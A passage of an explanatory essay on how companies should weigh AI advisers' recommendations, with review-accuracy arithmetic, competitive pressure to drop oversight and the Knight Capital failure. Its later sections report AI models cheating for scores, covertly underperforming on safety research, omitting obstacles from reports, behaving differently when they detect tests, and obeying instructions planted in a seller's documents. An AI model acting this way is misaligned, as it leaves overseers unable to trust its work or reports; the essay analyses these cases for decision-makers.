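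People followed a chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time in one study and ignored correct advice two-thirds of the time in another, probably partly because of the order of events. The people in Berger and colleagues' figures had already given an answer when the AI contradicted them, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. The Nvidia forecasters don't fit this pattern neatly, since they wrote down a forecast before talking to ChatGPT and then changed it. The advice also differed, because a chatbot gives arguments for its answer, while many of the older systems gave only a label or a probability.

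If the order does matter, the coffee machine maker could make both mistakes in the same decision. An analyst who starts by asking the model which countries to consider may accept a poor list, and a chief executive who has already settled on Brazil may dismiss a correct warning about the manufacturer.

### When overriding pays

The board can't eliminate either mistake, but it can ask whether human review does more good than harm. Suppose the choice has two options, such as buying the manufacturer or not. Let a be the probability that the AI's recommendation is right, d the probability that the reviewer overrides it when it is wrong, and f the probability that the reviewer overrides it when it is right. The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer overrode it:

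accuracy with review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

Without review, accuracy is simply a. Subtracting a from the expression above leaves (1 − a)d − af, so review improves accuracy only if

d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer overrides 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. She is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but she still lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones. To raise accuracy, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

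The required ratio rises steeply as the AI gets more accurate. At 95% accuracy it has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99. With the 99% accurate AI, the same reviewer would correct 3 errors in 1,000 recommendations and introduce about 50.

Several of the experiments allow estimates of d and f. The table's last column shows d ÷ (d + f), the AI accuracy above which review by these people would make decisions worse on average.

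| People reviewing the advice | Wrong advice overridden (d) | Right advice overridden (f) | d ÷ f | Review hurts if AI accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 2.8 | 73% |
| Shaw and Nave, with payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 45% | 18% | 2.5 | 72% |
| *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes* | 35% | 18% | 1.9 | 66% |
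| Palod and colleagues, visible reasoning | 46% | 25% | 1.8 | 65% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 1.6 | 62% |

The row for Berger and colleagues is a rough estimate from their averages, and it assumes that people never abandoned an answer when the AI agreed with it. The rows for Shaw and Nave slightly overstate how well the reviewers did, because the puzzles had more than two possible answers. Across their three experiments, people given wrong advice rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. A board choosing among five countries might likewise reject a bad recommendation and pick another bad country. If it found the right alternative only half the time, the ratio it needs would double.

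None of these groups would improve on an AI that was right 90% of the time. But most of their members were not experts with private information about the case, as the hotline staff were and directors sometimes are. A director who knows that the manufacturer's largest customer is about to leave might have a very high ratio for that objection, even if she is generally poor at judging recommendations.

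The formula also treats d as fixed when the AI improves, which probably overstates how well the reviewer would catch a better system's errors. Those errors are likely to be subtler, and the reviewer gets less practice at finding them. If the coffee machine maker considers two acquisitions a year and its AI is right 99% of the time, it can expect one wrong recommendation in fifty years.

### Unequal stakes

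The rule changes when the two mistakes cost different amounts. Let C be what the company loses by overriding a right recommendation, and L what it saves by overriding a wrong one. Review is worth having, apart from the reviewer's own cost, if (1 − a)dL is greater than afC, or

d ÷ f > [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (C ÷ L).

Suppose the AI recommends the Brazilian purchase. As before, success would gain €100 million and failure would lose €300 million, so these are C and L. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio falls from 9 to 3. The reviewer whose ratio is 6 is now worth having. If the company always follows the recommendation, its expected result is

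0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = €60 million.

With her review, it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 300 = €64.5 million.

The reviewer makes the company's decisions less accurate but more profitable. If the company measured only how often its reviewers were right, it would conclude that it should get rid of her.

The same figures give a different rule when the AI recommends against buying. If the board buys anyway, it loses €300 million if the advice was right and gains €100 million if it was wrong, so the required ratio is 27. The board should therefore be much readier to stop a purchase the AI favours than to make one it opposes. In practice, a chief executive who is keen to buy may push the board the other way.

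For a single decision, the director only needs to compare her confidence in the recommendation with the purchase's break-even point of 75%. If she thinks the recommendation to buy is 70% likely to be right, she should vote against the purchase even though she believes the AI is probably right.

### Rare, large errors

Deference is most tempting when an adviser is nearly always right, and the argument for it can be sound on average. Suppose a larger company follows an AI system that recommends acquisitions. Of every hundred, 99 gain €10 million each and one loses €600 million. The average result per acquisition is

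0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 600 = +€3.9 million,

so following the system is better than buying nothing.

The chance that the first 50 acquisitions all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the company will more likely than not have made €500 million without seeing the system fail. Suppose it also employs the reviewer who catches 30% of wrong recommendations and blocks 5% of right ones. Over those 50 acquisitions, she would have blocked two or three good deals, costing the company about €25 million, and prevented no bad ones. Her employer would seem to have good reason to let her go, even though her review adds an average of about €1.3 million per recommendation.

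The company can also earn the average only if it survives its losses. If losing €600 million would bankrupt it, it couldn't make up the loss with gains from later acquisitions. Its directors and employees therefore can't rely on the average in the way that an investor with small stakes in a hundred such companies can.

Even the case for the reviewer depends on what share of the largest errors she would catch, which the company probably doesn't know. She catches 30% of wrong recommendations overall, but the largest errors may be easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones. A valuation with an extra zero would stand out, while an unreported tax dispute might not. If she would catch only 2% of the €600 million failures, she would save the company €0.12 million per recommendation and cost it about €0.5 million in blocked deals. The company can't tell from fifty successful acquisitions whether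 30% or 2% is closer to the truth, because none of them involved a large error for her to catch.

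## The pressure to decide faster

Even a good reviewer needs time to do the work. AI tends to reduce the time available for review, though nobody intends this, because it speeds up the analysis before a decision but not the directors' own thinking.

### How deliberation becomes the bottleneck

Suppose an important decision takes the coffee machine maker ten days. Analysts spend eight of them gathering and analysing information, and the directors spend two deliberating. The company then adopts an AI system that does the analysts' work 20 times faster, in 0.4 days, so the decision takes 2.4 days. The directors still deliberate for two days, but that is now 83% of the total instead of 20%.

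A manager who wants to speed up the decision further has little to gain from better AI, because the two days of deliberation would remain even if the analysis were instant. If the directors skipped deliberation, the decision would take 0.4 days, and the speed-up over the original ten days would rise from about 4-fold to 25-fold.

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

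overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s].

Here p is 0.8 and s is 20, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 5.

| Analysis | Total time | Share spent deliberating | Speed-up with deliberation | Speed-up without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 days | 20% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 times faster | 3.6 days | 56% | 2.8 | 6.25 |
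| 20 times faster | 2.4 days | 83% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 days | 96% | 4.8 | 125 |

Skipping deliberation saves the same two days in every row, even though deliberation looks more wasteful as the AI gets better. The proportion of time saved matters to a team that makes one decision after another. In 240 working days, it could make 24 decisions with the original process, 100 with the faster AI system, and 600 if it also stopped deliberating. A company that is buying one manufacturer would only finish two days earlier. It could instead use some of the time the AI saves to deliberate longer. If the directors doubled their deliberation to four days, they would still decide in 4.4 days, less than half the original time.

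Companies may reduce board oversight in small steps. The directors might start approving proposals by email between meetings, then review only those above €50 million, then only those the system marks as unusual. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a similar process in a hypothetical story. People check an AI system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct anything, the company drops the checks for efficiency.

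The company's evidence for doing so may be weaker than it thinks. A clean record is weak evidence against rare, large errors, and a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will also report finding nothing to correct.

### The argument that competition removes human review

Several writers about AI risk argue that competition will force companies to give up human review even if their executives want to keep it. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

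1. Companies that decide faster beat their slower rivals.
2. Human review makes decisions slower.
3. So companies that keep human review lose to companies that drop it.

Hendrycks describes this pressure as evolutionary. In his scenario, companies first use AI for tasks such as writing emails and eventually for the strategic decisions that chief executives make. They give it open-ended goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose business to those that don't, so unreviewed AI spreads even if no executive changes his mind.

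Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the same pressure from the executive's side. A chief executive gets an advanced AI "aide" because his competitors are using them to make faster and better decisions. The aide achieves what he wants, but he understands very little of how. It also advises him on what to do next, and its advice keeps proving good. Aguirre asks when the executive's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". In a later passage on AI far beyond human ability, he imagines a chief executive whose entire company works at 100 times his speed. The company would do nearly five months of work in each of his working days.

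*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the pressure reinforces itself. Once AI-run operations set the pace of an industry, other companies need more AI to keep up. Their people lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly expensive. Companies surrender authority without intending to, because each step looks sensible and saves time or money.

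*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. The paper expects AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a serious disadvantage. It also points out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over. If the coffee machine maker stops training people to value acquisitions, its reviewers will get worse at catching errors, so review will be less useful and the company will have more reason to drop it.

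These predictions concern much more capable AI than companies had at the time, and none is based on a comparison of companies that kept review with companies that dropped it. But the mechanism is familiar. Suppose two rivals each earn €10 million a year while both review their AI's decisions. If only one drops review, it earns €12 million by moving faster and the other earns €6 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, both make more mistakes, and each earns €8 million. Each company earns more by dropping review whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn €8 million instead of €10 million.

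That result depends on the numbers, however. If the only company to drop review earned just €9 million because of expensive mistakes, it would have no reason to go first. The conclusion therefore holds only if the gain from speed exceeds the cost of the errors that review would have caught. This condition is easily met where review makes decisions worse anyway, as it can with a very accurate system.

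### Whether faster companies win

The classic evidence on decision speed comes from the early personal computer industry. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) opens with Gavilan Computer, which had leading-edge technology and $31 million from venture capitalists. The company lost its lead through delays and indecision. "We missed the window," one executive said. Gavilan filed for bankruptcy in October 1984.

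Eisenhardt studied eight other microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985. Her team interviewed every top manager at each company and reconstructed ten strategic decisions, such as whether to form an alliance or develop a new product. Four companies took six weeks to four months over each decision, and the other four took six to eighteen months. Eisenhardt reports that the fast companies performed better, which supports the premise that deciding faster helps a company compete.

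The way the fast companies reached their decisions gives the argument less support. Eisenhardt found that they used at least as much information as the slow ones, and often more, although earlier researchers had assumed that executives decide quickly by analysing less, consulting fewer people and avoiding conflict. The fast companies relied on up-to-date figures about their operations and competitors rather than on forecasts. They also considered more alternatives and took advice in two layers, giving particular weight to experienced counsellors. Concentrating power in the chief executive did not reliably speed up decisions, and conflict did not slow companies down as long as they had a way of resolving it.

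So the fast companies decided quickly without giving up deliberation. AI might help other companies do the same, since it can supply current figures and generate alternatives. Even the fastest decisions in the study took about six weeks, so two days of deliberation would have been a small part of that time.

Eisenhardt studied only eight companies and developed her explanations from the same cases that support them. Success may have made companies faster, because a team whose recent decisions worked out has less to argue about. Eisenhardt also deliberately chose an industry where speed was likely to matter. An earlier study of four microcomputer firms by Bourgeois and Eisenhardt, *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, describes an industry where opportunities opened and closed quickly but a mistake could force a company out of business. If both are true, a company gains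 little from making faster but worse decisions.

Moving first is profitable when a company can keep something from the rivals who follow. The coffee machine maker's rivals can't buy the Brazilian manufacturer once it has been sold, and customers who have stocked up on one brand's capsules are reluctant to switch machines. Moving first is much less profitable when rivals can copy the product and learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

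Caution seems to have been an advantage in the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which had a reputation for careful deployment, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit notorious for lax safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss these results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, and they think safety was part of the reason for them.

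Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the outcome is still undecided for Tesla, which has also been aggressive. Cars are also a favourable example for caution, because everybody can see whose car crashed and a regulator can take the company's cars off the road within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and competition from TikTok pushed other companies towards feeds driven by recommendation algorithms.

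When a hasty acquisition fails, it may take years to tell whether haste was to blame, as with social media. But the buyer bears much of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking raced to cut safety because they could leave other people to bear the consequences. A company has more reason to be careful with its own €300 million, although a chief executive who expects to leave in two years may not have the same reason.

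### Whether companies can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with their opponents that human review slows decisions. They write that if a person must approve everything an AI system does, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. But they do not think such approval is the only way to keep control. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, limit its access, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold. They also think people rarely need superhuman speed. Where they do, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools handle the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole.

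Most of these alternatives suit systems that make many similar decisions. If an AI agent sets thousands of prices a day, a company can watch for odd ones and reverse them. But a company that makes two acquisitions a year has no stream of them to monitor, and it can't easily reverse either one. For strategic decisions, approval beforehand is therefore still the main safeguard. It is also practical, because spending two days on each acquisition takes only four days of the directors' time a year. They couldn't give that much thought to each of several thousand prices.

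Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to adopt AI too slowly for a sudden loss of control. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement.

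Both sides have been partly right so far. AI advice has spread quickly among executives, much as it did among doctors, but few companies let it make strategic decisions. That aggressive minority matters most to the competitive argument, because a single reckless rival in Brazil could put pressure on everyone else. But this would happen only if its recklessness were profitable, and it might instead overpay for a bad manufacturer and leave the market to the others.

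The two sides agree more about where this leads than about how quickly it will happen. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra asks whether humans will end up as chief executives in name only because every other company lets AI make its decisions. Narayanan replies that we are "definitely headed for that world". He compares the change to the adoption of the internet, which no company could now do without, and expects it to take decades. He isn't sure it is a safety risk. Cotra fears it could begin inside AI companies within a few years, leaving governments too little time to respond.

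Narayanan also doubts that an AI system could be good at running companies in any absolute sense, because success means having an edge over competitors, who can use the same system. This weakens the promise that a company will get ahead by handing over its decisions. The pressure to do so remains, because a company that refuses can fall behind competitors that use the system, even if it gives nobody an advantage once everyone has it.

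### What it costs to wait

A board can decide whether to wait two days for a review without settling this debate. In the earlier Brazilian purchase example, review raised the expected result from €60 million to €64.5 million. At 10% annual interest, receiving €60 million two days later costs about €33,000, far less than the €4.5 million gain.

The real danger is that a rival buys the manufacturer in the meantime. If q is the chance of that, review is worth the delay as long as

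(1 − q) × 64.5 > 60,

which means that q must be below about 7%. For most acquisitions, the chance of losing the deal in any given two days is far lower. Negotiations take months, and a buyer can often get the seller to promise not to talk to anyone else for several weeks. If the manufacturer is up for auction and bids close tomorrow, the chance may be close to 100%.

A longer delay can be worth even more if the company learns something from it. Suppose the company could first sell its machines through a Brazilian distributor for six months, and would then know for certain whether the purchase would succeed. It would buy only in the good case, which has a 90% chance in this example, for an expected gain of 0.9 × €100 million = €90 million, ignoring the cost of the trial and the delay. Waiting would be better than buying now unless a rival had more than a one-in-three chance of buying the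 manufacturer first. Real trials are less informative, so the actual threshold would be lower. But executives are probably better at judging whether a rival is about to buy the manufacturer than whether an AI system's valuation of it is right.

Speed matters most when an opportunity will soon disappear and a mistake would be small or easy to correct. If a competitor cuts its prices in the week before Christmas, the coffee machine maker gains more from a roughly right answer that day than from a perfect one in January. Waiting makes more sense when the opportunity will still be there next month and a mistake would last for years, as with building a factory or entering a new country.

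The auction is harder because both the deadline and the stakes are real. The directors can still deliberate before it opens, agreeing on the highest price they would pay and on which discoveries, such as an undisclosed tax dispute, would make them withdraw. On the day, they only have to stick to those limits.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of an automated system that traded faster than the firm's staff could understand what was happening. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

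Knight used software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. To take part in a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for its eight servers. The new code was meant to replace an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the switch that had once turned that function on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the servers. Nobody else checked his work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

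When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old function, which was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

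Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight's monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop the orders. The positions totaled over 3,000 times that limit.

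Speed was only part of the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss, about twice as long as the disaster itself lasted. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody knew there was a problem.

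Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013). *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses had pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy. By July 2013, Knight had merged with another trading company.

The decisions that went wrong at Knight were tactical, though their consequences were strategic. Joining the new programme was a choice about the direction of the business, and people made it at their own pace. The server made tiny choices about how to carry out customers' orders, and it followed fixed instructions rather than advising anyone. No director could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, so Knight needed an automatic limit that people had thought through beforehand. The coffee machine maker needs the same kind of limit for an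 AI agent that changes its Brazilian prices overnight. It doesn't need to rush the purchase of the manufacturer, because no part of an acquisition has to happen in 45 minutes.

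## When the adviser's aims differ from the company's

An AI adviser can do harm through a fault, as the server that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital did. Unlike that server, which had no aims of its own, an adviser can also do harm by working competently towards something the company doesn't want. Misalignment is the usual name for a difference between the aims an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend.

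Suppose an AI adviser values ten acquisitions for the coffee machine maker over several years. If each valuation is wrong by about €10 million in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about €32 million (10 × √10). If the adviser favours growth and overvalues every target by €10 million, the total is wrong by €100 million. On any single acquisition the two errors are the same size, so a director who later discovers an error can't tell whether it was random or came from the adviser's preference for growth.

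A company can more easily rely on an adviser it doesn't understand when it only fears ordinary error. If the adviser was right on 90% of similar questions, the company can expect roughly the same again without knowing how it reaches its answers. A good record is less reassuring if the adviser's aims differ from the company's, because most of the record may come from cases where the difference didn't matter. An adviser that favours this year's revenue and one that favours the company's long-term health will both recommend repairing a broken production line, but they may disagree about closing the research department. To foresee that disagreement, the board would need to know the adviser's aim, which it can't see and can't infer from a record of repair decisions.

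### When a measure replaces the goal

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A company therefore needs to be able to set and revise its goals. It also needs a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disruptions to its plans, and departments and systems whose goals fit its own. By this definition, a company can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If an adviser gradually changes the company's goals, the company may have lost control even if it meets all its targets.

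Chin and colleagues think this can happen when companies take their objectives from AI-written roadmaps. They argue that AI consulting systems are typically optimised for short-term measures such as revenue growth, cost reduction and market share, and that purposes which are harder to measure get left out.

Suppose the coffee machine maker could sell through discount chains, which would add €8 million to next year's profit and then cost it €3 million a year for five years as the brand lost its appeal. Or it could open repair shops, which would add €2 million a year for six years. The first plan loses €7 million overall and the second gains €12 million, but an adviser that scores plans on next year's profit will recommend the discount chains. Neither total includes the value of keeping the founder's promise to repair every machine the company has ever sold, and some directors may consider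 keeping that promise the point of the business.

There is little evidence that AI advisers generally favour the short term. In the trendslop study, almost all the models preferred the long term, so a chatbot asked an open question probably won't push for quarterly revenue. The danger is greater when someone gives the system a number to raise. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is older than AI, and give the example of the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded staff for the number of accounts each customer opened. Staff allegedly responded by opening fake accounts.

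Human employees often account for goals that nobody mentions, such as not embarrassing the company, but an AI system may not. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company faced a boycott and fired its chief executive. Chin and colleagues write that, according to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The offending slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval.

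The AI tool did what staff asked, so this is at most a mild case of misalignment. The public noticed the mistake at once. But Chin and colleagues warn that with strategic goals, a company's stated objectives can drift away from its real values without any single decision looking like a mistake.

Training may cause a similar substitution inside the model. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) add that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly.

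In tests by the security company Gray Swan, models differed widely in how often they pursued a better score instead of the task itself. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

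These tasks were scored, but nobody can score a recommendation to buy a manufacturer until years later. Until then, the closest thing to a score is the reader's approval. A model that learned to seek high scores might therefore try to make recommendations the chief executive likes, which would look the same as sycophancy.

### Doing less without saying so

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on AI safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes much of the report, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026).

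OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did almost equally well on both versions.

| Attempts included | Gap between the two versions |
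|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. The last row links the gap to ethical doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it, since the attempts that raised doubts may have differed in other ways. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra was too cautious about work that seemed dangerous. Safety research can seem dangerous because some of it involves tasks such as training a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, but could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

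In 0.25% of employees' everyday safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so. In one case, a researcher asked it to export data that included another model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. The 0.25% is probably a minimum, because the experiment showed that Astra's work could fall short even when its reasoning stated no such decision.

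The experiment shows that a leading commercial model can do less than its best and let the user think otherwise, and that the way somebody describes the work can trigger this. It doesn't imply that Astra gives bad advice about acquisitions, because it involved programming and the problem was specific enough to depend on how OpenAI described the task. But questions about how to close a factory or sell to an army might raise similar doubts. Suppose the coffee machine maker asks for a plan to close its Italian plant and gets a thin one full of unresolved obstacles. The board may conclude that closure is impractical, without knowing that the model could have written a better plan and had, in effect, advised against closure.

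OpenAI's newer models have a related fault that matters more directly to a buyer. In a safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A summary that left out the Brazilian manufacturer's tax dispute would be such an omission, whether the cause was a hidden aim or poor summarising.

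Researchers had seen deliberate withholding before in artificial settings. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests, run with the independent evaluator Apollo Research, in which models withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. These models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But in January 2026, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* by the law firm CMS reported that AISI had no evidence of models strategically underperforming unless someone prompted them to. Astra's behaviour doesn't clearly overturn that finding, since it may not have been strategic, but the customer receives the same poor work whether it was or not.

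### When models recognise a test

Developers catch some of these problems in testing, before companies rely on a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model was not honest about what it had and hadn't done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). But test results are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in real use, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

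Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work, Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The possibility that this was an evaluation appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of cases from real use.

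All six models did worse in the test than in real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they thought someone was watching. The researchers caution that they could match the test to real situations only roughly. Performance seems to have depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

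This makes test results hard to correct. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share r of real cases, recognises a share t of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The test will then show a rate of

(1 − t) × r.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and behaves well in all of them. If the test shows bad behaviour in 1% of all cases, the real rate is 5%, because all the bad behaviour came from the 20% of cases the model didn't recognise. But if recognising a test makes the model behave worse, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the real rate may be below 1%. A company that doesn't know which applies can't tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

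OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. Part of the evidence is a test with a planted opportunity to cheat, which Sol took most of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived, and that in at least half of the attempts Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. According to Transformer, Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release and concluded that the model's awareness of being evaluated limited what the tests could show. Astra may still be better behaved than Sol, but it is hard to say by how much.

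The coffee machine maker would face the same difficulty if it invented a Brazilian manufacturer to test whether its adviser reports bad news. OpenAI found that models detect made-up data, inconsistencies in the results their tools return, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response. A test using an invented company would probably contain all three.

### Suppliers, sellers and their interests

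Even an AI adviser with no aims of its own may serve somebody else's. Its supplier earns more when customers use more AI, so it would benefit if the adviser recommended that. Chin and colleagues mention PromptQL, whose engineers charge $900 an hour to help companies run AI analysts and shape their wider AI strategy. Because PromptQL sells AI analysts, it has an interest in how many its clients decide they need. Human consultants have similar conflicts of interest, and such a conflict doesn't prove that the advice is biased.

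There is clearer evidence that a supplier can change the adviser without its customers' agreement. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, complained publicly that her team's results with Claude had worsened after an update in February 2026. According to her figures, which Chin and colleagues quote, the team put in the same effort, but Claude made 80 times as many requests and produced 64 times as much text. This is one customer's account, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted the result. But a company that had carefully tested Claude in January would have been relying on a system that behaved differently by March.

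Asking another supplier's model could reveal a bias toward the first supplier's own products, but would be less likely to reveal a bias toward spending on AI that both models share. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, and all three benefit when companies buy more AI.

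The seller of the Brazilian manufacturer has a more immediate interest in the advice. An AI adviser reads the seller's documents and website, which could contain text that the model treats as an instruction, such as one to describe the manufacturer's debts as minor. Chin and colleagues cite work showing that such planted instructions can produce answers that look just like legitimate ones. Fakti reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attacks of this general kind succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

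Even a low rate may not protect a buyer who receives thousands of pages from one seller. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 40 will succeed with probability

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%.

A model that resists one attempt is likely to resist similar ones, so real attempts would probably succeed or fail together, and the true figure may be much lower. This is also the easiest of these problems to investigate afterwards, because the planted text stays in the documents, whereas an aim acquired in training leaves no trace there.

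### Losing the ability to disagree

Staff who can form their own view of the Brazilian market have a chance of noticing bad advice, whatever caused it. Evidence is growing that people who rely on AI get worse at working without it. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and co-authors (2026), in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they solved 57% of the test problems and gave up more often than people who had never had the assistant, who solved 73%.

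Professionals may lose skills too. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and co-authors, doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations detected fewer growths, which suggested a loss of skill. A study closer to the board's problem, by Rani and co-authors (2026), found that AI tools helped people spot misinformation at first, but after prolonged use people became worse at spotting it without the tools.

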